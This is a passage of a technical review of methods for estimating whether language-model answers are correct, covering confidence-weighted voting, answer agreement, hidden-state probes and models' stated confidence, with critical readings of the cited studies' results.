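Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence across eight model settings and five datasets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Six methods each used a signal from a different family: probes, token entropy, answer log-probability (whose meaning may reverse when reasoning is on), trace length, agreement and hesitation words. The seventh combined all six. Weighting might help the right answer win when it is in the minority, but it changed the winner in only 1.5%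 of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. The test used only eight attempts per vote and didn't cover methods that discard low-confidence attempts before voting.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in 2022. When they weighted PaLM's votes by the average probability of each response, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% without weights. The model gave nearly the same probability to every response, so the weights had little effect.

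Bahuguna also examined answer tokens, measuring the gap in log-probability between the chosen option letter and the runner-up in a second set of 12,672 responses from Qwen2.5 7B. Even when a response disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Large gaps were somewhat more common for right answers than for wrong ones across questions, but there was no measurable difference among attempts at the same question, which are the ones a vote has to choose between.

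### Agreement as a confidence signal

Agreement is better at predicting which answers are right than at correcting the wrong ones. In Althoubi's tests, its AUROC was as follows:

| Model | Datasets | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3 32B | MATH-500 | 0.939 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other four combined | 0.805 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 32B | Other four combined | 0.830 | 0.893 |

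On MATH-500, agreement had a higher AUROC than trace length in all four Qwen3 settings. A formula that combined agreement with the five other signals did no better than agreement alone on the four datasets that Althoubi hadn't used to fit it.

These results are compatible with a high collision index because right answers can coincide even more often than wrong ones. A wrong answer that wins with four of eight votes has an agreement of 0.5, while the right answer to an easy problem may get all eight. Like other signals, agreement can also score well just because it is lower on hard questions.

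In all four rows, agreement was slightly less informative with reasoning on. But reasoning lowered the AUROC on only three of the five datasets, and the four reasoning models as a group did marginally better than the four settings without reasoning.

### The guessing ceiling

Agreement had much lower AUROCs on multiple-choice questions than on MATH-500, and lucky guesses explain part of the difference. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. Suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and chooses at random on the rest. Then

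a = K + (1 − K) × c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

At best, a signal ranks every answer the model knows above every wrong answer. It can't distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a lucky guess scores higher than a wrong answer only half the time. Among the right answers, the share that the model knew is K/a and the share that it guessed is (1 − K)c/a. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

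ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma 3 12B chose the right option in 38.6% of its GPQA-Diamond responses, excluding those that matched none of the options. This gives K = 0.136 / 0.75 = 0.181. Knowledge therefore accounts for 47% of its right answers and guessing for the other 53%, so the ceiling is 0.47 + 0.265 = 0.735. Agreement between its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor when the maximum is 0.735 instead of 1. On a true-or-false test with 70% accuracy, the ceiling would be 0.79.

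All 16 multiple-choice results in the study were at least 0.094 below their ceilings, and the ceilings explain only some of the low scores. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so guessing rarely succeeds. Qwen3 8B with reasoning on had a ceiling of 0.989 there, but its agreement had an AUROC of only 0.723. Consistent errors are a more likely cause of that gap than lucky guesses.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the model never does worse than chance. On some questions, the model chooses the same tempting wrong option nearly every time. A signal that could detect those questions might exceed the ceiling, but agreement is unlikely to, because the repeated answers nearly all match.

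### When every factual answer is the same

Liu found that a model often gives the same factual answer on every attempt. Qwen3 14B answered each of the 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times at a temperature of 1, and on 40% of them all ten answers fell into one cluster. Liu calls this response homogenization. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so it can't rank them and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

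Liu looked for a cause by using 200 of the questions to compare models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model on example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses in which one is preferred to the other. The table shows the share of questions with a single cluster.

| Models | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
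|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | Not available | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that training after the base stage causes homogenization and that DPO is mainly responsible. The large difference in Qwen3 supports the first claim, but that comparison doesn't separate the training stages. The evidence that DPO is mainly responsible is weak. The increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is five questions, and the average number of clusters fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63) as during DPO (to 8.01). Tulu 3 also had DPO and hardly changed, so the effect depends on the details of the training.

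The 40% figure depends on how Liu grouped the answers and how long they were. The main method merged answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, which could merge two sentences that differ only in a name. On the 200-question set, this method found a single cluster for 28.5% of questions, while the largest of three entailment models, which check meaning more strictly, found one for 9.0%. A looser comparison of meaning on all 790 questions found one for 79%. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions with a single cluster from 32% to 8%. The abstract reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions, possibly because that test grouped answers differently.

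Even with the strict entailment model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 0.511. All the answers fell into a single cluster on 9% of questions, which is too few to explain such a low score, so homogenization is probably not the main problem on this dataset. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a model can repeat these as consistently as it repeats correct answers.

### Errors that repeat every time

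Homogenization is harmful only when the repeated answer is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases using questions from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ. It defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further answers sampled from the model.

They tested confidence signals separately on these errors and on all other errors, each time against right answers. Averaged over four models and both datasets, the AUROCs were:

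| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| p(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The low score for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If a wrong answer doesn't vary across repeated samples, a right answer can at best tie with it, so we should expect an AUROC near or below 0.5. The other two signals, which use token probabilities and the model's judgment of its own answer, were also much weaker on these errors. Those results are more informative because the definition doesn't involve either signal.

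Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than at 1, so the counts of self-consistent errors would probably be lower at 1.

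Asking a different model can reveal some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But in exploratory tests with three Claude models, Ding found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Repeated attempts take a lot of computation for reasoning models. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3 wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens per problem with reasoning on as with it off, and eight attempts multiply that total by eight. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, examined how much each additional attempt improves a confidence signal.

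They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) on 17 tasks in mathematics, other sciences and the humanities. Most tasks were multiple-choice subjects from MMLU-Pro. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For k attempts, they computed

combined confidence = ½ × agreement + ½ × mean stated confidence

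The mean covers only the attempts that gave the most common answer. The AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks, were:

| Signal | Attempts | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
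| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, two attempts with the combined signal gave a higher AUROC than eight attempts with either signal alone. With two attempts, agreement can only be 1 if the answers match or 0.5 if they don't, so many right and wrong answers tie. Stated confidence breaks those ties. For example, if the answers match on each of two questions, but the model's average stated confidence is 0.95 on one and 0.7 on the other, the combined scores are 0.975 and 0.85.

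The exact weights given to the two signals hardly mattered, as long as both contributed. Combining them helped most when there were few attempts, and helped less as the number of attempts grew and the signals became more correlated.

Agreement alone had a lower average AUROC than stated confidence at every number of attempts tested, but not on every task. With eight attempts, agreement had a higher AUROC on AIME (0.900 against 0.817) and law (0.668 against 0.594), and a slightly higher one on physics and engineering. Del and colleagues also compared high and low reasoning effort in gpt-oss-20b and found that, for the same number of tokens, agreement was much less informative at high effort. Fewer of the longer high-effort traces fit in a fixed token budget, so this does not necessarily mean that each attempt contains less information.

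Replacing one stated confidence with the combined signal from two attempts raised the AUROC by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other areas. Del and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do best in mathematics because developers have trained them most heavily on it. However, most of the extra gain in mathematics comes from AIME, a dataset of only 60 problems, where the AUROC rose by 0.231. The other two mathematics tasks, GSM8K and the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, gained 0.090 and 0.068, an average of 0.079.

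Agreement also predicted correctness much better on some math benchmarks than on others. With eight attempts, its AUROC was 0.900 on AIME but 0.707 on GSM8K, where it fell to 0.597 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems, so a large share of the remaining errors may be ones that agreement can't detect, either because the model repeats the same mistake every time or because the answer key is wrong.

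## Reading correctness from the model's hidden states

Agreement can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and after a chain of thought the probabilities of the answer tokens are usually close to 1. Researchers use probes to look for information about correctness that neither signal contains. For each token, every layer of the model produces a hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token's probabilities, but hidden states can also contain information that has little effect on them.

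### How to train a probe

Training a basic probe takes three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong.
2. Software records the hidden state h at one layer and one token of each response.
3. A logistic regression learns one weight for each number in h, so that its output fits the marks as closely as possible.

The output is

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

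where w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 1.5, the probe's confidence is 0.82, and if it is −1.5, the confidence is 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each hidden state lies along it. Some researchers use a small neural network instead. To choose the layer, they usually train a probe at each one and keep the probe that does best on separate questions.

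Results on the training answers mean very little. A hidden state in Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 numbers, so with 100 marked answers, some direction will almost always perfectly separate the answers marked right from those marked wrong, even if the marks are random.

If a probe predicts correctness on new questions, the hidden states contain information related to correctness, but the model may not use this information. The probe may have learned to recognize hard questions or a particular answer format instead of mistakes. If a probe fails, the information may still be present at another layer or token.

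### The exact answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested where in a response to apply a probe. They let four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer freely. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, only "Hartford" determines whether the response is correct. The researchers call such tokens exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them. In a later study, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), GPT-4o located them with 96.6% accuracy.

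The table shows AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions and a mathematics dataset. Logits are the raw scores that the software converts into token probabilities.

| Signal | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the response | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
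| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probes did best at the exact answer tokens, usually in the middle to later layers. In these columns, their AUROC was 0.04 to 0.21 higher than that of logits from the same tokens. The gap was larger on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. For Mistral, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on Winobias, compared with 0.53 for the lowest logit.

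A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77. Like the known-entity features, this signal depends only on the question, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

The probe worked better at the last exact answer token than at the first, whereas entropy is most informative at the first. Once the model has written "Verm", the probability of "eer" mostly reflects spelling. But the hidden state at "eer" can combine information from the question and the full name "Vermeer", which may help a probe detect whether the name fits the question.

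Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes identified questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Consistent errors are therefore hard to recognize from hidden states too, although the probes had to distinguish them from every other pattern, not just from correct answers.

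In another test, the probe chose one of the model's 30 answers to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks tested, and by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but was occasionally right. Question difficulty can't explain the gain, because the probe was choosing among answers to the same question. However, the model's usual answer in that group is wrong by definition, so almost any other way of choosing would look good. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can represent the right answer internally and still write a wrong one.

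### Different directions for different tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, and the probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and other factual questions, or different tests of common sense. These AUROCs are weak evidence that the model represents correctness in one general way, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6 to allow for reversed signals, and the lowest logit in the exact answer usually did as well as the transferred probe. Yax and colleagues similarly found that trained predictors reproduce the model's output probabilities when the questions are unfamiliar.

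Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, offer a geometric explanation. They showed five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters questions followed by ready-made answers. For each question, they took the hidden state after the right answer and subtracted the average hidden state after the wrong ones. The average of these differences over 50 questions gives a direction:

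direction = average of [h(question, right answer) − mean h(question, wrong answers)]

An answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction. The best layer was 56% to 70% of the way through the network.

The researchers calculated separate directions for ARC-Challenge science questions, MMLU biology questions, and TruthfulQA. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. No pair in any model had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

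Random error also pushes these cosines toward zero, because each direction is estimated from only 50 questions. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios that Armstrong and colleagues report, even two independent estimates of the same direction might have a cosine of only about 0.35 to 0.7. This expected cosine is lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers describe as having the most clearly separated directions. The directions probably differ between tasks, but by less than the raw cosines suggest.

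The transfer results also suggest that the direction differs between datasets. In the three smallest models, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 5 to 20 percentage points more accurate on MMLU biology than choosing by probability. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction calculated from TruthfulQA. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

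Even on its own dataset, the ARC direction was a modest confidence signal, with an AUROC of 0.693 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, against 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. It also depended on the answer format. When the researchers used it to choose among five free-form answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's ordinary answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test answers that follow a chain of thought.

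### Intermediate answers and single sums

A reasoning model often reaches several intermediate answers before its final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, then used a language model to extract and grade the answer in each part. The probe was a small neural network that took the last layer's hidden state at the part's last token as input, though in many cases a linear probe was sufficient.

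The table shows AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. They did worse on KnowLogic, but so did the probe trained on KnowLogic, so the low scores partly reflect a harder test. Transfer hurt calibration more than ranking. On AIME, a probe trained on AIME had a calibration error of 0.10, while the transferred probes had errors of 0.25 to 0.31.

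Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict if the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the part of the trace leading to that answer and about 69% halfway through, and it peaked at 79%. Later parts of a trace often recheck an answer the model has already written, so the early predictions may rely on that answer rather than on foresight.

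Stopping the trace once the probe's confidence score for an intermediate answer was high enough cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

Probes can also examine a single calculation. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. If the two disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake.

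One version of the probes relied on the fact that, in later layers, the model's hidden states for the digits 0 to 9 lie roughly on a circle. This lets a probe convert an angle into a digit. For example, 252 degrees is seven-tenths of a full turn, so it corresponds to 7. Most versions of the error detector were right more than 90% of the time on a test set where half the model's answers were wrong.

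A probe might predict the correct sum by adding the numbers itself. To check, the researchers used an early layer to read the original numbers, which they recovered almost perfectly, but probes at early layers could not predict the correct sum. The correct digit became readable only in later layers, which suggests that the model had done at least part of the calculation.

The detectors trained on bare sums also worked on word problems. Sun and colleagues took GSM8K problems that require only addition, changed the numbers, and had the model write each step as an equation. The detectors were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the word problems. They may transfer so well because the model performs the same operation at the same symbol in both settings. The result covers only the first digit and neatly formatted equations, and most of the evidence comes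 from one small model.

When asked to redo the steps that the detector had flagged, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 real errors. Under most versions of the request, all 22 falsely flagged steps stayed correct.

### A signal the model may not use

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest AUROCs for complete traces. The researchers trained linear probes at the last token of traces for 100 MATH-500 problems, then tested the probes for five models on 200 other problems. The second column gives cross-validation results, obtained by repeatedly training a probe on four-fifths of the 100 problems and testing it on the rest.

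| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The headline figure of 0.95 comes from Qwen2.5 3B, and the other four models did much worse on new problems. In a separate analysis of 89 traces from the same model, the AUROC at the last token was only 0.800.

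The study's settings limit chains of thought to 512 tokens, which may have made some errors easy to detect. A trace that stops there without an answer counts as wrong, and a probe could easily tell an unfinished calculation from a finished solution. Unfinished traces might also explain why Qwen2.5 72B solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model, and why its probe had the highest cross-validated AUROC, at 0.977.

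Yuan and colleagues call the signal "hidden" because a probe of the hidden state at the end of the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the word counts of that step. But the hidden state also contains information about the question, which the word counts mostly lack, so the probe could have scored higher by detecting which problems are hard.

A control for difficulty suggests that much of the probes' signal reflects how hard the problem is. The control compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, using five traces for each of 50 problems. In four models, the average probe scores of right and wrong traces differed by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. In the DeepSeek model, the difference was in the opposite direction but not statistically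 significant. Each comparison relied on only 13 to 24 problems.

The mathematics probes also did poorly on ARC-Challenge, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B. For the 7B model, a probe trained on ARC reached 0.69 on new questions, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that the mathematics probe missed. For the 3B model, the ARC-trained probe also scored 0.54, so the mathematics probe's low score is little evidence of poor transfer.

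Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve answers:

- Shifting hidden states away from the "error" direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a strong shift lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6.
- Choosing the best of 12 traces by probe score gave the 3B model an accuracy of 62%. A random choice gave 56%, and a majority vote gave 75%.
- Asking the model to try again after a wrong answer gained 1 point, even when the researchers used the answer key to decide when to ask.
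- Mixing hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt in equal parts reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it tracks correctness but doesn't produce it. The shifting experiment supports this most directly. Mixing hidden states from two traces is weaker evidence because it may disrupt the computation whatever the signal's role. The poor choice among 12 traces is better evidence that the probe barely distinguishes attempts at the same problem than that the signal isn't causal. In the one exception to the failures, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved, but judging by the percentages, this was probably a difference of only two attempts in 15.

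In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) separate detecting an error from predicting its effect. They wrote false intermediate results into chains of two to four calculations, for example by adding 1 to a result or multiplying it by 10. Linear probes distinguished the altered chains from the originals with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model settings. AUROCs stayed above 0.91 for types of error that weren't in the probes' training data.

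The same probes could not predict whether the false result would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53). Asking the models to rate their confidence didn't help either, because nearly all the ratings were at one end of the scale or the other, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable.

These probes had learned to recognize altered text, so a probe trained on final answers might have done better. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and a model may represent a false statement in its prompt differently from its own mistake. In the four settings without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, so there were few right answers that the errors could make wrong.

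When Goel and colleagues had the models recalculate the false result, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of cases instead of 96% to 100%, but without a corresponding gain in accuracy. The state the probe detected was therefore probably not the main cause of the wrong answers.

### A large test on unseen datasets

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared probes and other methods on 347,496 traces from six reasoning models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained each method on ten datasets and tested it on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The results are averages over models and test datasets.

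| Method | Input | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text encoder with a layer for the trace's structure | Text of the trace, divided into parts | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Simple graph network | Hidden states, one per part | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Complex graph network | Hidden states, one per part | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| Convolutional network | Hidden states, one per part | 0.653 | 0.165 |
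| Token-level classifier | Statistics of token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | Hidden state of one part | 0.598 | 0.197 |

The best AUROC came from a separate language model that read the text of the trace, not the hidden states. Among the methods that used hidden states, more elaborate architectures did not reliably perform better. The complex graph network, which represents logical and semantic links between parts of the trace, had an AUROC only 0.003 higher than the convolutional network's, and its calibration error was worse.

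Testing on unseen datasets probably explains much of the gap between these results and AUROCs of 0.8 to 0.95. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their method on the same mathematics dataset, it had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and above 0.9 on AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model. In this test, it averaged 0.598. But the subjects also changed, and many of the test questions have a fixed set of options, so lucky guesses lower the highest possible AUROC. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also used one hidden state from each part of the trace, rather than the hidden states at the exact answer tokens, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal.

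Probes can also fail to transfer from one mathematics dataset to another. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes for seven reasoning models on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with marked errors. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, and from 0.31, which is worse than guessing, to 0.76 on GSM8K. Part of the problem was that one model often gave its GSM8K answers in a format that the exact-match grader rejected.

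Small samples help explain the highest scores. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a much larger collection of hard mathematics problems. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.81 for both models on new problems from the same sources.

Much of that information was also visible in the text. A classifier using only eleven features of the trace, such as how often the model backtracked and where the answer appeared, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probes' advantage of 0.03 to 0.04 was statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful gain. The text encoder's success in the larger benchmark is consistent with this result.

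The probes are probably detecting difficulty in part. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained classifiers on how a probe's score changed over the trace, and these predicted wrong answers almost as well from the first 5% of the trace as from all of it. A model will often not have made its mistake by then, but its hidden states may already reflect that the problem is hard. Recognizing difficulty helps a probe less on the large benchmark, which calculates AUROC within each dataset before averaging. A probe that had only learned that legal questions are harder than arithmetic would score no better than chance.

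### Finding the step where a trace fails

Even a probe that reliably detects wrong answers may not reveal what went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tested this by restarting traces at regular intervals, usually eight times from each point, and counting how often the model still reached the right answer. They then sorted the wrong traces into three groups:

- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded from any point, including the start.
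- In a near miss, it could still succeed from the last point tested.
- In a single-step failure, it could succeed up to some step but almost never afterward.

If the success rates at five successive points are 60%, 50%, 60%, 0% and 0%, the trace failed between the third and fourth points.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B model's probe classified 81% of single-step failures as correct, compared with 47% of near misses. Capability gaps were about as hard to detect as single-step failures. One possible reason is that a trace that makes an error and then continues consistently looks much like a correct one, while a near miss may still show signs of doubt.

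The order reversed when the researchers trained another probe on the success rates. This probe tended to score single-step failures lower than near misses. The two probes used the same hidden states but differed in several ways besides their training labels, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Locating the failed step was even harder. The median failed step came 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the failure.

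For the 4B model, the researchers trained probes specifically to find the failed step and tested them on 2,289 traces. None of the ten training runs produced a probe that beat the length rule. Averaging the predictions of five runs did beat it in one of two versions, so the hidden states probably contain some information about where the failed step is. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only one type of probe, and it did worse than the length rule in all five runs.

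The result might have been better with less noisy labels, since each success rate came from only 4 to 16 attempts. A software error also took the final step's hidden state from an earlier step in about half the traces. The arithmetic probes and the step scores from token probabilities are meant to detect errors in individual steps. That is a different target from the step that makes a trace unrecoverable, which isn't always the first one with an error because the model may correct an early mistake.

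Restarting the trace at different points is a more direct way to find the failed step. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that narrows down the step's location, and it came within two steps in 80.4% of cases. This figure overstates the search's accuracy because the search used the same success rates that defined the failed step. The search tested an average of 6.6 points per trace with at least four new attempts at each, so it needed an average of at least 26 continuations per wrong answer.

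## What models say about their own confidence

Unlike a probe, stated confidence needs only the model's text. It can provide information that trace length and agreement don't, but its quality depends on when the model gives the rating and how developers trained the model.

### Asking before and after reasoning

Researchers use different prompt formats to ask models for their confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four. One asked for an answer and a confidence directly, and another asked the model to reason step by step first. A third asked for a confidence at each step, and the fourth asked for five guesses with a confidence for each. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models choose from ten labeled ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

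The timing of the rating changes what it measures. With q for the question, r for the trace and a for the answer, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities:

confidence before reasoning = P(correct | q)

confidence after answering = P(correct | q, r, a)

A model's confidence can mean the chance that it will answer the question correctly, or the chance that a particular answer is right given the reasoning trace that led to it.

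In one example, a person catches the flu, and after two rounds 196 people have been infected. The model has to find how many people each person infected per round. Before reasoning, it rated its chance of success at 0.80. It then set up the equation 1 + x + x² = 196, found no whole-number solution and settled on 14. After answering, it lowered its rating to 0.30. The correct equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13. The model could have solved this problem, but its reasoning showed clear signs that this attempt had gone wrong.

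If a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts, the best confidence rating it can give before reasoning is 0.6 every time. After answering, the best rating could be close to 1 on successful attempts and close to 0 on failed ones.

### Forcing a trace on simple facts

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether a reasoning trace improves stated confidence even when the question doesn't require reasoning. They gave 270 open-ended questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, MMLU and SimpleQA (a set of short questions about obscure facts), and the math questions came from GSM8K and AIME.

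The researchers controlled the length of the trace by cutting it off at a set number of tokens. If the model ended the trace earlier, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model then gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. For comparison, the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten answers generated without a trace.

| Questions | Signal | Mean tokens | Share correct | AUROC |
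|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Stated confidence, no trace | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, short trace | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no trace | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, short trace | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, the reasoning trace barely changed accuracy but raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. On mathematics questions, it doubled accuracy but raised AUROC less, and stated confidence came close to semantic entropy only with traces of about 3,500 tokens. However, the two signals were measured on different answers, because semantic entropy was computed from answers written without reasoning.

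Podolak and Verma explain the improvement by comparing a trace to repeated sampling, since both bring up competing answers. On their account, the stated percentage summarizes how strong the competing answers in the trace were, and the model can't directly read out how uncertain it is. For example, when asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model considered London, then Cambridge, then Oxford, which it rejected because Oxford's museum is the Ashmolean. It answered Cambridge with 95% confidence.

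To test this, Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini read only the trace and predict which answer DeepSeek would give. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the entropy of this prediction separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so they overlapped only partly. The prompt also asked for the correct answer to be included among the options, so whenever DeepSeek was wrong, GPT-4o-mini had at least one competing option, which could have raised the entropy of its prediction.

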